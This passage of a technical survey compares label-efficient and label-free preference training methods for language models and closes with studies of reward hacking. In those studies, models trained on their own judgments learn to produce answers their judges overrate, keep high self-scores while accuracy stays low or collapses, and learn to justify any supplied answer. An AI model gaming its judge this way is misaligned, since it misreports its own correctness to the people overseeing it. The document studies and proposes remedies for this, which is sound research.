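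When He and colleagues reran the first round of DICE on HH-RLHF, the win rate fell from 84.9% after DPO to 82.9%, even with the best settings they found, although the score from a separate reward model rose. DICE's large gains on UltraFeedback may therefore not carry over to other annotated data.

They also measured how often the implicit reward agreed with GPT-5.2 on two random answers from the current Ultra-DPO model. Agreement was 60.3% early in training and 54.6% at the end, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. DICE's figure of 69.8% may be higher because its test pairs were unusually easy for the implicit reward, though the data and judges also differed. A signal this weak can help as a small addition to human labels, but relying on it alone would be risky.

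### SSPO turns single answers into labels

Many projects have a few annotated pairs and a large collection of ordinary answers intended for SFT. Lee, Lim and colleagues train on both with SSPO, the method they present in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025). One of their experiments used 611 annotated pairs (1% of UltraFeedback) and 20,786 single answers from UltraChat, the public dialogues used to train Zephyr.

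SSPO scores each answer with SimPO's length-averaged log-likelihood. It looks for the threshold $\delta$ that separates the score distributions of chosen and rejected answers in the annotated pairs with the fewest errors. It then treats every UltraChat answer that scores above $\delta$ as good and every one below as bad. For an answer with score $r$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(r-\delta)$ if the answer is treated as good and $-\log\sigma(\delta-r)$ if it is treated as bad.

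Training begins with only the annotated pairs and gradually shifts towards the single answers. By the end, the annotated pairs can have as little as 2.9% of the weight, which is their share of the data.

A theorem gives conditions under which a perfect threshold exists. Suppose the scores of chosen and rejected answers have means $\mu_w > \mu_l$ and tails no heavier than those of normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_l$. Let there be $n$ annotated pairs, and choose $t_1$ and $t_2$ so that

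$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right) \le \varepsilon$$

If $\mu_l + t_1 = \mu_w - t_2 = \delta$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ every rejected answer in the pairs scores below $\delta$ and every chosen one above it.

The condition is much stronger than it looks. With 611 pairs, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and equal standard deviations, $t_1$ and $t_2$ must each be about 4.5 standard deviations, so the two means must be about nine standard deviations apart. If the means are only one standard deviation apart and the scores are normally distributed, the best threshold sorts 69% of answers correctly. The theorem also applies only to the annotated pairs, not to the UltraChat answers that the threshold is supposed to label.

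A single threshold is also a weakness because the pairwise loss compares answers to the same prompt, which doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. A dull answer to a simple question may have a higher average likelihood than an excellent poem, and SSPO could then label the poem as bad.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SSPO nevertheless scored far above methods that used only the same annotated pairs.

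| Training of Mistral-7B-Instruct | LC win rate, 1% of pairs | LC win rate, 10% of pairs | MT-Bench, 1% of pairs | MT-Bench, 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| ORPO | 15.0% | 16.7% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| DPO, plus SFT on the UltraChat answers | 26.5% | 29.5% | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The fourth row, from an appendix, gives the fairest comparison because its method uses the same data as SSPO. That method treats every UltraChat answer as good, with no threshold, and still scores within 0.2 and 0.5 points of SSPO. Nearly all of SSPO's advantage over DPO therefore comes from having more answers to imitate, and there is little evidence that the threshold helps.

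The size of the gain from UltraChat is surprising, since the base version of Mistral scored only 8.4% after SFT on the full set of those dialogues. Scores for the starting model and for SFT alone would help explain the gain, but Lee, Lim and colleagues don't report them. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SSPO reached 14.8% with 1% of the pairs, less than a point above SimPO, and 20.7% with 10%. Both figures are below the 22.9% usually published for that model without further training, so the absolute scores should be treated with caution.

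### What a small number of labels buys

*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence on the number of labels. Its method, SPA, is similar to DICE. SPA trains an SFT-only Mistral-7B on a few annotated pairs, then uses implicit reward to rank two new answers to each of thousands of unlabelled prompts. The model's LC win rate was 7.6% before preference training.

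| Annotated pairs from UltraFeedback | DPO on the pairs | Followed by two rounds of SPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (about 500) | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1.7% (about 1,000) | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 3.3% (2,000) | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 10% (about 6,000) | 11.4% | 18.5% |

With the new prompts, 1,000 annotated pairs did slightly better than 6,000 pairs alone. The scores in the DPO column are probably too low, because Kim and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1, well above the best values in the wider search by Gorbatovski and colleagues. SPA also has no length penalty, and its raw win rate with 2,000 pairs, 19.9%, exceeds its LC win rate.

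The choice of pairs matters when there are so few. Three random sets of 2,000 pairs led to LC win rates between 13.8% and 16.4%. Kim and colleagues also tried using no annotated pairs, computing the score by comparing an instruct model with its base model, and the LC win rate rose only from 10.1% to 11.6%. That experiment used a different starting model, but it suggests that even a few hundred labels guide the ranking better than instruction tuning does.

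SPA may also help explain why DICE declines in later rounds. SPA always measures the implicit reward against the original SFT model, so the score keeps the effect of the annotated pairs. In a one-round test, this gave 15.1%, compared with 13.7% when the score used only the two most recent models, as DICE does. SPA's third round used new prompts and lowered the LC win rate from 16.2% to 15.4%, a much smaller fall than DICE's.

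More labels help, but each one adds less. SSPO rose from 26.7% with 611 pairs to 30.0% with 6,113 and 32.4% with all 61,135. Ultra-DPO with half of HH-RLHF's labels beat every competing method that used all of them, but half is still about 85,000 human comparisons.

Labels might also spread further through a model's internal representations than through its word probabilities. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) takes this approach and reports that small models did no better than chance when prompted to label pairs on subjective questions.

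| | DICE on zephyr-7B-beta | Ultra-DPO on HH-RLHF | SSPO with 1% of UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New annotated pairs | None after the first DPO run | About 170,000, ranked by people | 611, ranked by GPT-4 |
| Starting model | DPO on about 61,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 | SFT on the answers people preferred | Mistral-7B-Instruct, with an undisclosed history |
| Reward model or filter | The model's own implicit reward | The model's own implicit reward | A threshold set by the annotated pairs |
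| Seed examples | About 10,000 of the original pairs, for replay | None reported | 20,786 answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Choice of prompts | UltraFeedback's | HH-RLHF's | UltraFeedback's and UltraChat's |

DICE uses no new annotated pairs during its own rounds, but its total includes every pair used to train its starting model. SPA's 2,000 pairs are easier to interpret as a total, because its starting model had gone through SFT but no preference training.

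## Rewards computed for each prompt instead of pairs

Most of the methods so far keep only one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, even when the model has written 16, and the DPO loss ignores how far apart their scores were. Reinforcement learning can use every answer and the size of every score. Without annotated pairs, however, the scores have to come from a calculation or another model.

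### Scoring a group of answers

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. In the form given in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

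Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with larger changes for larger advantages. A cap limits how far one batch can move the policy, and a KL penalty usually keeps the policy near a reference model.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of −0.8, −1.0, −1.2 and −2.0. The mean is −1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the advantages are 0.99, 0.55, 0.11 and −1.65. A method that pairs the best answer with the worst would use only the first and last. GRPO also reinforces the second answer and has little effect on the third.

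The older algorithm PPO trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory but makes the result depend on the other answers in the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people therefore often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt.

Comparing answers only within a group avoids a weakness of SSPO, which used one threshold for answers to different prompts. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 produce the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1, so tiny differences in reward can cause large updates.

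### Likelihood under a separate model

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, compute the reward without asking any model for a verdict. A second, frozen model, the verifier, reads the answer and assigns a probability to each token. The reward is the average log-likelihood:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\pi_\phi(z_s \mid x, z_{<s})$$

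Here $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier and $z_1,\ldots,z_S$ are the answer's tokens. Cross-model entropy is the negative of this quantity, so a low value means the verifier assigns high probability to the answer's tokens.

Likelihood might track quality because an instruction-tuned verifier has learned to write good answers, so it often assigns low likelihood to wrong facts and empty phrases. In one published example, a thoughtful answer has a cross-model entropy of 0.6 and a vacuous one has 3.4, with surprisal rising where the vacuous answer becomes a tautology. A separate verifier may also catch errors that the policy makes confidently, whereas a reward based on the policy's own confidence would reinforce them.

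In the main experiments, each token gets its own reward, based on how its likelihood compares with those of the tokens at the same position in the other answers to the prompt. This is harder to justify, because the fortieth token of one answer may complete a word while the fortieth token of another begins a new point. Gorbett and Shirazi describe the token-level version as a heuristic.

The reward can also favour the wrong things. Without the division by length, its expected value is

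$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi\big) - H(\pi_\theta)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. Maximising the reward therefore draws the policy towards the verifier and also makes its answers less varied. At the optimum, the policy would give only the verifier's single most likely answer to each prompt. A penalty for leaving the reference model would counteract this, and the paper mentions one as a safeguard, but the listed settings give it a weight of zero.

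Averaging over tokens further encourages repetition. If a 100-token answer averages −0.8 and the model appends 100 repeated tokens that the verifier predicts almost perfectly, at −0.05 each, the average rises to −0.425. Stock phrases also benefit because cross-model entropy, unlike MIPO's reward, doesn't correct for answers that would fit many prompts. It also penalises unusual words and little-known facts, even when the words are apt and the facts are true.

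Some of the published failures are fluent but wrong. When asked for the capital of Australia, one trained model named Canberra but added that it was the country's largest city and lay on the northern coast. The untrained model had given only the correct name. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse into repetitive or uniform answers, but they trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts.

### Small gains on instruction-tuned models

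The prompts came from UltraFeedback, without its answers or rankings, and each received eight new answers. The starting models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and came from four families. Some were only pre-trained, one had also been through SFT, and two were instruction-tuned. The verifier was a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters according to the main text, but 1 billion according to the appendix.

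GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. The table averages their verdicts and counts ties as half a win.

| Starting model | Training before | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against a small instruct model, before | Same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Pre-training only | 71.4% | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pre-training only | 55.0% | 6.5% | 9.8% |
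| Gemma-3-1B | Pre-training only | 61.2% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | SFT | 61.4% | 31.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 53.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 52.5% | 20.2% | 21.7% |

In the third column, 50% means that training made no difference. The opponent in the last two columns is Gemma-3-1B-it or Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, both far weaker than GPT-4 Turbo. None of the figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

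The evidence that the two instruction-tuned models improved is weak. With 805 verdicts, the standard error is at most 1.8 points, so both win rates are within two standard errors of 50%, which would mean no change. The gains on pre-trained models are clearer, but those models remain far behind ordinary instruct models. After training, Llama-3.2-1B won only 6.5% of comparisons with its own instruct version, down from 7.2%.

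Gorbett and Shirazi write that cross-model entropy "matches DPO" on the SFT model. But in a direct comparison it clearly lost to the DPO-trained version of OLMo-2-1B, winning 44.0%. The SFT model had won 40.8%, so cross-model entropy closed about a third of the gap. Against the Gemma model, the two methods were closer, with cross-model entropy winning 36.2% and DPO 37.6%.

A control experiment used a verifier with random weights, whose likelihoods carry no information about answer quality. Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with it still beat its starting point in 55.8% of comparisons, a larger lead than either instruction-tuned model achieved with a real verifier. On Qwen, every real verifier gave a higher win rate, at least 59.2%, and larger verifiers generally helped more. Information from the verifier therefore contributes to the improvement, at least on Qwen. The instruction-tuned models had no such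 control, so their small gains can't be attributed to that information.

The choice of verifier also affects the result. Qwen2.5-0.5B beat its starting point in 63.0% of comparisons when it served as its own verifier, and in 70.0% when a Gemma 4 model was the verifier. RENT, an earlier method that rewards a model's own confidence, reached 58.0%. On the two instruct models, RENT was 0.8 and 2.8 points behind cross-model entropy, differences too small to be reliable.

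### Rubrics and checks written from the prompt

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, specify what each prompt requires before the policy writes any answers, rather than relying on a likelihood, which depends on everything about an answer at once. Their reward applies the same criteria to every answer to a prompt and needs no reference answers.

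GPT-5 reads each prompt and writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge can assess one at a time. Separately, Qwen3-30B-A3B looks for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed opening, and writes a short Python program for each. It leaves facts, style and meaning to the judge. The pipeline tests each program and discards any that still fail after three rewrites.

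During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The weighted average is the rubric score $s_r$. The same model also gives the answer an overall score out of 10, which becomes $s_g$ after division by 10. The share of programs that the answer passes is $s_c$. The reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

or $(s_r + \alpha s_g)/(1+\alpha)$ if the prompt has nothing to check. The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. Weng and colleagues expect the overall score to be most useful early on, when answers still differ greatly in quality.

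For example, a prompt might ask for a kettle advertisement of under 100 words that mentions the guarantee. An answer might meet rubric criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but miss one with a weight of 1, giving $s_r = 5/6 \approx 0.83$. If it mentions the guarantee but is too long, $s_c = 0.5$. With an overall score of 8 out of 10, the reward is 0.71 at the start of training and 0.67 at the end. Breaking the word limit lowers the reward more at the end because the overall score no longer offsets it.

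Weng and colleagues trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt. Because the rewards are graded rather than pass-or-fail, they did not divide by the standard deviation and instead multiplied each answer's difference from the group mean by 6. In a diagnostic run, this version improved faster than the standard one.

Four models were trained on about 13,000 prompts covering explicit instructions, creative writing and decisions with incomplete information. The average score covers five benchmarks: two that test explicit instructions, two that test writing, and a newer version of Arena-Hard.

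| Starting model | Average, before | Average, after | Arena-Hard v2, before | Arena-Hard v2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.3 | 39.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.4 | 60.1 | 14.7 | 22.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 63.9 | 71.9 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7 | 65.4 | 30.6 | 38.5 |

All four improved on every benchmark. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on the maths test GSM8K barely changed, from 96.4% to 96.6%, whereas DPO had sharply lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score. The five benchmarks don't include AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench, so these gains can't be compared with the DPO and ORPO baselines.

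A controlled test with the DeepSeek model comes closer to such a comparison. It changed only the reward and included Skywork, a reward model trained on preference data.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
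| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The full reward performs about as well as Skywork on writing. Its advantage is on IFEval, which tests the kind of explicit instruction that the programs check. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of avoiding preference labels, because the full reward uses a 35-billion-parameter judge while Skywork is an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

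Breaking a request into criteria does not by itself make a judge accurate. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a scorer prefers the better answer, the Qwen3.5 judge reached 80.0 with its overall score alone and 77.0 with the rubric alone. Combining them gave 84.7, and adding the programs gave 85.1, one point above Skywork. With the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the rubric alone reached 72.2 and the overall score alone 66.3. Rubrics may help weak judges most, while a strong judge's overall score also reflects qualities that no criterion mentions.

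The programs matter more for training than their 0.4 points suggest. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts whose answers differed in how many constraints they met, and scored the same 16 answers to each prompt ten times. The top-ranked answer met every checkable constraint 69.5% of the time with the programs, compared with 48.0% without them. The programs also reduced the share of cases in which rescoring moved an answer across the group's average, from 18.6% to 11.8%. Those remaining cases would still have pushed the policy in opposite directions on different scorings.

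The rubrics do not have to come from GPT-5. When the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote them, the full reward's RewardBench score fell only to 84.5, though the team did not repeat the reinforcement learning with those rubrics. The judge is harder to remove because it has to score every answer during training. This scoring lengthened each step by 43.5%, even when it ran in parallel with generating new answers. The judge also gives the policy a fixed target to exploit.

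### Labels that predict one another

A pre-trained model may already have a concept of a helpful answer before anyone trains it as an assistant. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses internal coherence maximisation (ICM) to try to draw out that concept. ICM starts with a set of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for the true-or-false labels that best fit together.

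For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model can infer each label when its prompt contains all the others as examples. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

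Suppose there are four claims, made up of two comparisons with each stated both ways round. If the labels follow a sensible idea of quality, the model might infer each from the rest with probability 0.9, so the sum of the log probabilities is $4\log 0.9 \approx -0.42$. Inconsistent labels that it can infer with probability 0.6 give −2.04. But labelling every claim true is even easier to predict, and a probability of 0.95 gives −0.21. With $\alpha = 50$, the initial setting, the scores before the penalty are about −21 for the sensible labels and −10 for the all-true ones. The all-true labels still score higher after a few contradictions are subtracted, so the algorithm also repairs contradictions directly.

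The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, assigns the label that is most probable under the model, and repairs any contradiction. It keeps the result if the score rises. To help it escape from poor early labels, it also sometimes keeps a result that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search continues.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description under the pre-trained model. The search therefore favours rules that are already simple under that model. This regularises training, meaning it discourages fitting arbitrary patterns. The paper describes the whole pipeline as semi-supervised, even though the search itself uses no labels.

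On preference pairs from Alpaca, ICM reached 68.0% agreement with the majority of four human annotators. Wen and colleagues report that this beat training on the dataset's ordinary human labels, which came from one annotator per pair. On tests of truthfulness and the correctness of maths solutions, ICM matched training on the true labels. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM's labels were no better than chance, because the model had not learned to associate the sun with quality.

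### The assistant trained on coherent labels

Wen and colleagues also ran the experiment with a chat assistant. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei later used ICM to label moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), but they attribute the assistant to the original paper.

The original experiment used nearly 400,000 preference examples from the training data of the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the human labels removed. ICM, run with Claude 3 Haiku, labelled 6,000 of them, and a first reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest. A final reward model trained on the whole set reached 75.0% accuracy on the original RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels.

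The pre-trained Claude 3.5 Haiku then underwent 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning against each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised one, as scored by the reward model used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. The result compares two short training runs, so it does not show that ICM can replace a full production process.

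The advantage disappeared in a later version of the experiment with a stronger model. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. Similarly, when reward models were trained on 5,000 pairs, ICM labels were slightly better than human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on Claude 4 Sonnet. Human labels had a large advantage on two difficult sets covering chat and maths, where the other reward models scored close to chance. Labels drawn from a model's own predictions can't easily correct its mistakes on such questions.

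Later work casts doubt on how much of the benefit depends on ICM itself. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the published code and settings but could not reproduce the original labelling results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. The search was also slow because the model had to re-evaluate every existing label at each step.

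Simpler techniques came close to the original scores. Shrivastava and colleagues report that putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. The examples presumably clarify the task even when their labels are wrong. On Alpaca and the maths data, fine-tuning on the model's own first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on true labels. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000 to 3,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained about ten more points, while most of the simple methods gained nothing. The team did not test ICM at that size.

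These tests also used convenient data, with balanced labels and no strong competing pattern. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used less convenient data. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. One method, which repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back as examples, ended up labelling all politically liberal answers as correct. The study did not run ICM, but the two methods often produce labels of similar accuracy. A coherent set of labels can therefore follow the wrong concept, and nobody would notice without any trusted labels.

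### Outside knowledge in the three rewards

All three methods avoid new preference pairs from human annotators, but they replace them with very different amounts of outside help.

| | Cross-model entropy (Gorbett and Shirazi) | Rubrics and checks (Weng and colleagues) | ICM assistant, first version (Wen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New annotated pairs | None | No pairs, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores every answer | None |
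| Starting model | Pre-trained, SFT or instruct | Released chat and reasoning models | Pre-trained Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Reward model or filter | Likelihood under a Gemma instruct model | The Qwen judge and short programs | A reward model trained on ICM's labels |
| Seed examples | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Choice of prompts | 5,000 from UltraFeedback | Two public datasets and 3,000 model-written prompts | Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference data |

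Cross-model entropy transfers all of the verifier's tendencies to the policy, including preferences from the verifier's instruction tuning. Like pairs made from a larger and a smaller model, it relies on another model being better at the task. But because it rewards resemblance to the verifier, it does little to train the policy to surpass the verifier.

Rubrics bring in narrower but more explicit knowledge. GPT-5 describes a good answer to each request without seeing any answers, and people can read and correct that description before training. The judge adds much more knowledge because it assesses every answer the policy writes. By the standard used for the other cases, these assessments are new annotations by a strong model, even though they are not pairs.

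ICM derives its labels from pre-training, a one-line task description and a rule against contradictions. The assistant trained on these labels comes closest to the stricter standard of using no annotated preferences anywhere, because neither the starting model nor the labels depended on earlier preference training. However, the prompts and candidate answers came from a dataset that Anthropic had assembled to train a commercial assistant, so people had already chosen which requests and comparisons to train on.

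## When a model learns to convince its own judge

When a model judges its own answers, the scores can rise either because the answers have improved or because the model has learned to produce what it overrates as a judge. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. In several experiments, they have therefore trained models on self-assigned rewards for problems with known answers, and hidden those answers from the judge.

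### An audit with hidden answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) ran such a test on GSM8K's school maths problems. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and graded them without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers that had passed over those that had failed. Afterwards, a program compared the model's answers to 1,319 test problems with the correct answers, which neither the judge nor the training had used.

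The experiment kept the model's accuracy low by requiring short structured replies and switching off its thinking mode, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to catch. The judge missed most of them. Over training, its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the model's true accuracy stayed at about 20%, widening the gap between the two from 51 to 74 points.

Zhou used the same algorithm and data but chose the pairs by true correctness. Accuracy rose by three points and the judge's over-reporting hardly changed, so DPO itself was not the cause.

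A little arithmetic shows how large the gap can become. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it fails. Then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

In one run, training raised $f$ from 0.65 to 0.91, while $m$ stayed near 0.04. At an accuracy of 0.20, these values give a gap of about 0.72, where the maximum possible is 0.80.

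| Qwen3 model and task | Accuracy before | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K, short format | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B, GSM8K, short format | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, a GSM8K variant, with written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. No result could violate the bound, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The bound limits how much a model can over-report but doesn't predict how much it will, which also depends on the judge. Llama-3.1-8B passed only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, and its gap grew less than Qwen's.

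The effect also varied with the random seed. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B and five seeds. In three runs the gap widened from 41 points to between 56 and 63, and in the other two the judge's pass rate did not rise.

The 74-point gap comes from a model that could not reason before answering, so gaps in ordinary use are probably smaller. In a coding test, Qwen3-1.7B was allowed to reason normally, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and judged them itself. For a single program per problem, the pass rate based on its own judgments was 20 points higher than the true rate. For the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

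The coding test involved no training. Picking the answer with the highest self-given score was enough to produce reward hacking, and self-rewarding methods choose their preferred answers the same way. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore treats selection among outputs as a separate route to reward hacking, alongside changes to a model's weights or prompts.

### Other judges accept the same errors

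If the model had only found quirks in its own grading, a different judge would catch the errors. Zhou had several other models grade the 4B model's answers, without training any of them. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each one accepted in a single run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the self-judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
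| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must agree | 44% | 55% |

Even the strict panel of three families passed 55% of the wrong answers in a single run. The average over three runs was 65%, so the single run made the panel look more reliable than it was.

Most of the panel's weakness came from each judge being too lenient, after training had made the answers more acceptable to all three. Zhou describes the errors as a shared blind spot, but the judges' tendency to err on the same answers accounts for only eight points of the panel's pass rate. If they had erred independently, the panel would still have passed 47%, the product of their separate rates.

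Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three panel members passed from 41% to 73%, but did not improve accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, passed 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% after it.

A theorem in the paper shows why a different voting rule would not help. Suppose each judge is more likely to pass an answer the more plausible it looks. Then any rule in which extra votes never hurt an answer will pass wrong answers more often as they become more plausible. Avoiding this requires at least one judge that responds to something other than plausibility.

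*Co-RL* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It trains several separate models at once, each on rewards derived from the others. Mixing model families and sizes and rephrasing the problems made the models' errors less correlated, and average scores on seven text benchmarks rose by 3.0% to 8.6% without using any true answers in training. Li reports that this diversity mitigates collapse, which is weaker than preventing it. However, all the models in *Co-RL* keep learning, whereas Zhou's panel was fixed.

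### Making the judge answer first

As a remedy, Zhou proposes making the judge write down its own answer before it compares anything. Qwen3-4B passed 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt only told it to solve the problem and reject if uncertain. When it had to write down its own answer first, and a candidate answer passed only if it matched, that rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases.

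This works because an independent solver passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its rate of false passes can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. This limit also serves as a test of independence, because a judge that exceeds it must be relying on the candidate answer.

Zhou also used the judge's own solution as the training reward, this time hiding the candidate completely. Over three runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly the same.

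The experiment is an easy test of the remedy. As a judge, Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems, but as a policy it got them right only 20% of the time because the short format kept it from reasoning. Letting the policy reason would have raised its accuracy much more simply. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the judge that solved problems itself had 2,048 and its reasoning mode on, so some of the improvement may come from extra thinking rather than independence.

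On harder problems, the remedy is partial at best. In the coding test with 16 candidates, having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the 8B judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, but raised the 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which essays and advice don't have.

### Early gains and a late collapse

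A model can also learn a great deal from rewards it gives itself before those rewards fail. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a model's own confidence as its only reward and matched the results of training with true answers on mathematics. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, obtained a similar result with a judge. Their model solved GSM8K problems, then read its own solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability the model gave to "Yes", and a variant of GRPO maximised it.

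Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a version trained on the true answers. This model could write out its reasoning, so it could earn more reward by getting more answers right.

With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and repeated the final answer, or asserted that it was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the judgments of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

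The collapse also shows that high accuracy at the start may not keep protecting a model throughout training. At 90% accuracy, the judge can over-report by at most ten points, but that limit rises if training lowers accuracy. Zhou's high-accuracy models stayed safe over short runs, but this is not evidence that they would stay safe over long ones.

Giving the judge a few correct answers made a large difference. When Rentschler and Roberts gave it the correct answer on a random 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the extended run. With 1%, accuracy slipped only slightly. They never gave these answers to the policy, and the judge worked without correct answers on the other prompts.

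However, rewarding a match with a known answer checks only the answer, not the reasoning. In another experiment, the training prompts included the correct answer, and models were rewarded either for matching it or for being judged correct. Both models learned to justify whatever answer the prompt supplied, even a random one at test time. Self-judging worked better here than the known answer when the judge was asked whether the reasoning led logically from the question to the answer. The model trained this way avoided the problem and stayed above 80% accuracy when the supplied answer was random.

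### When confidence helps and when it hurts

The rise and fall has a general explanation in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). Take majority voting, which rewards an answer if it agrees with the most common one among several samples. If $p$ is the current probability of the majority answer, an update that fully maximised this reward, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for leaving the current policy, would change it to

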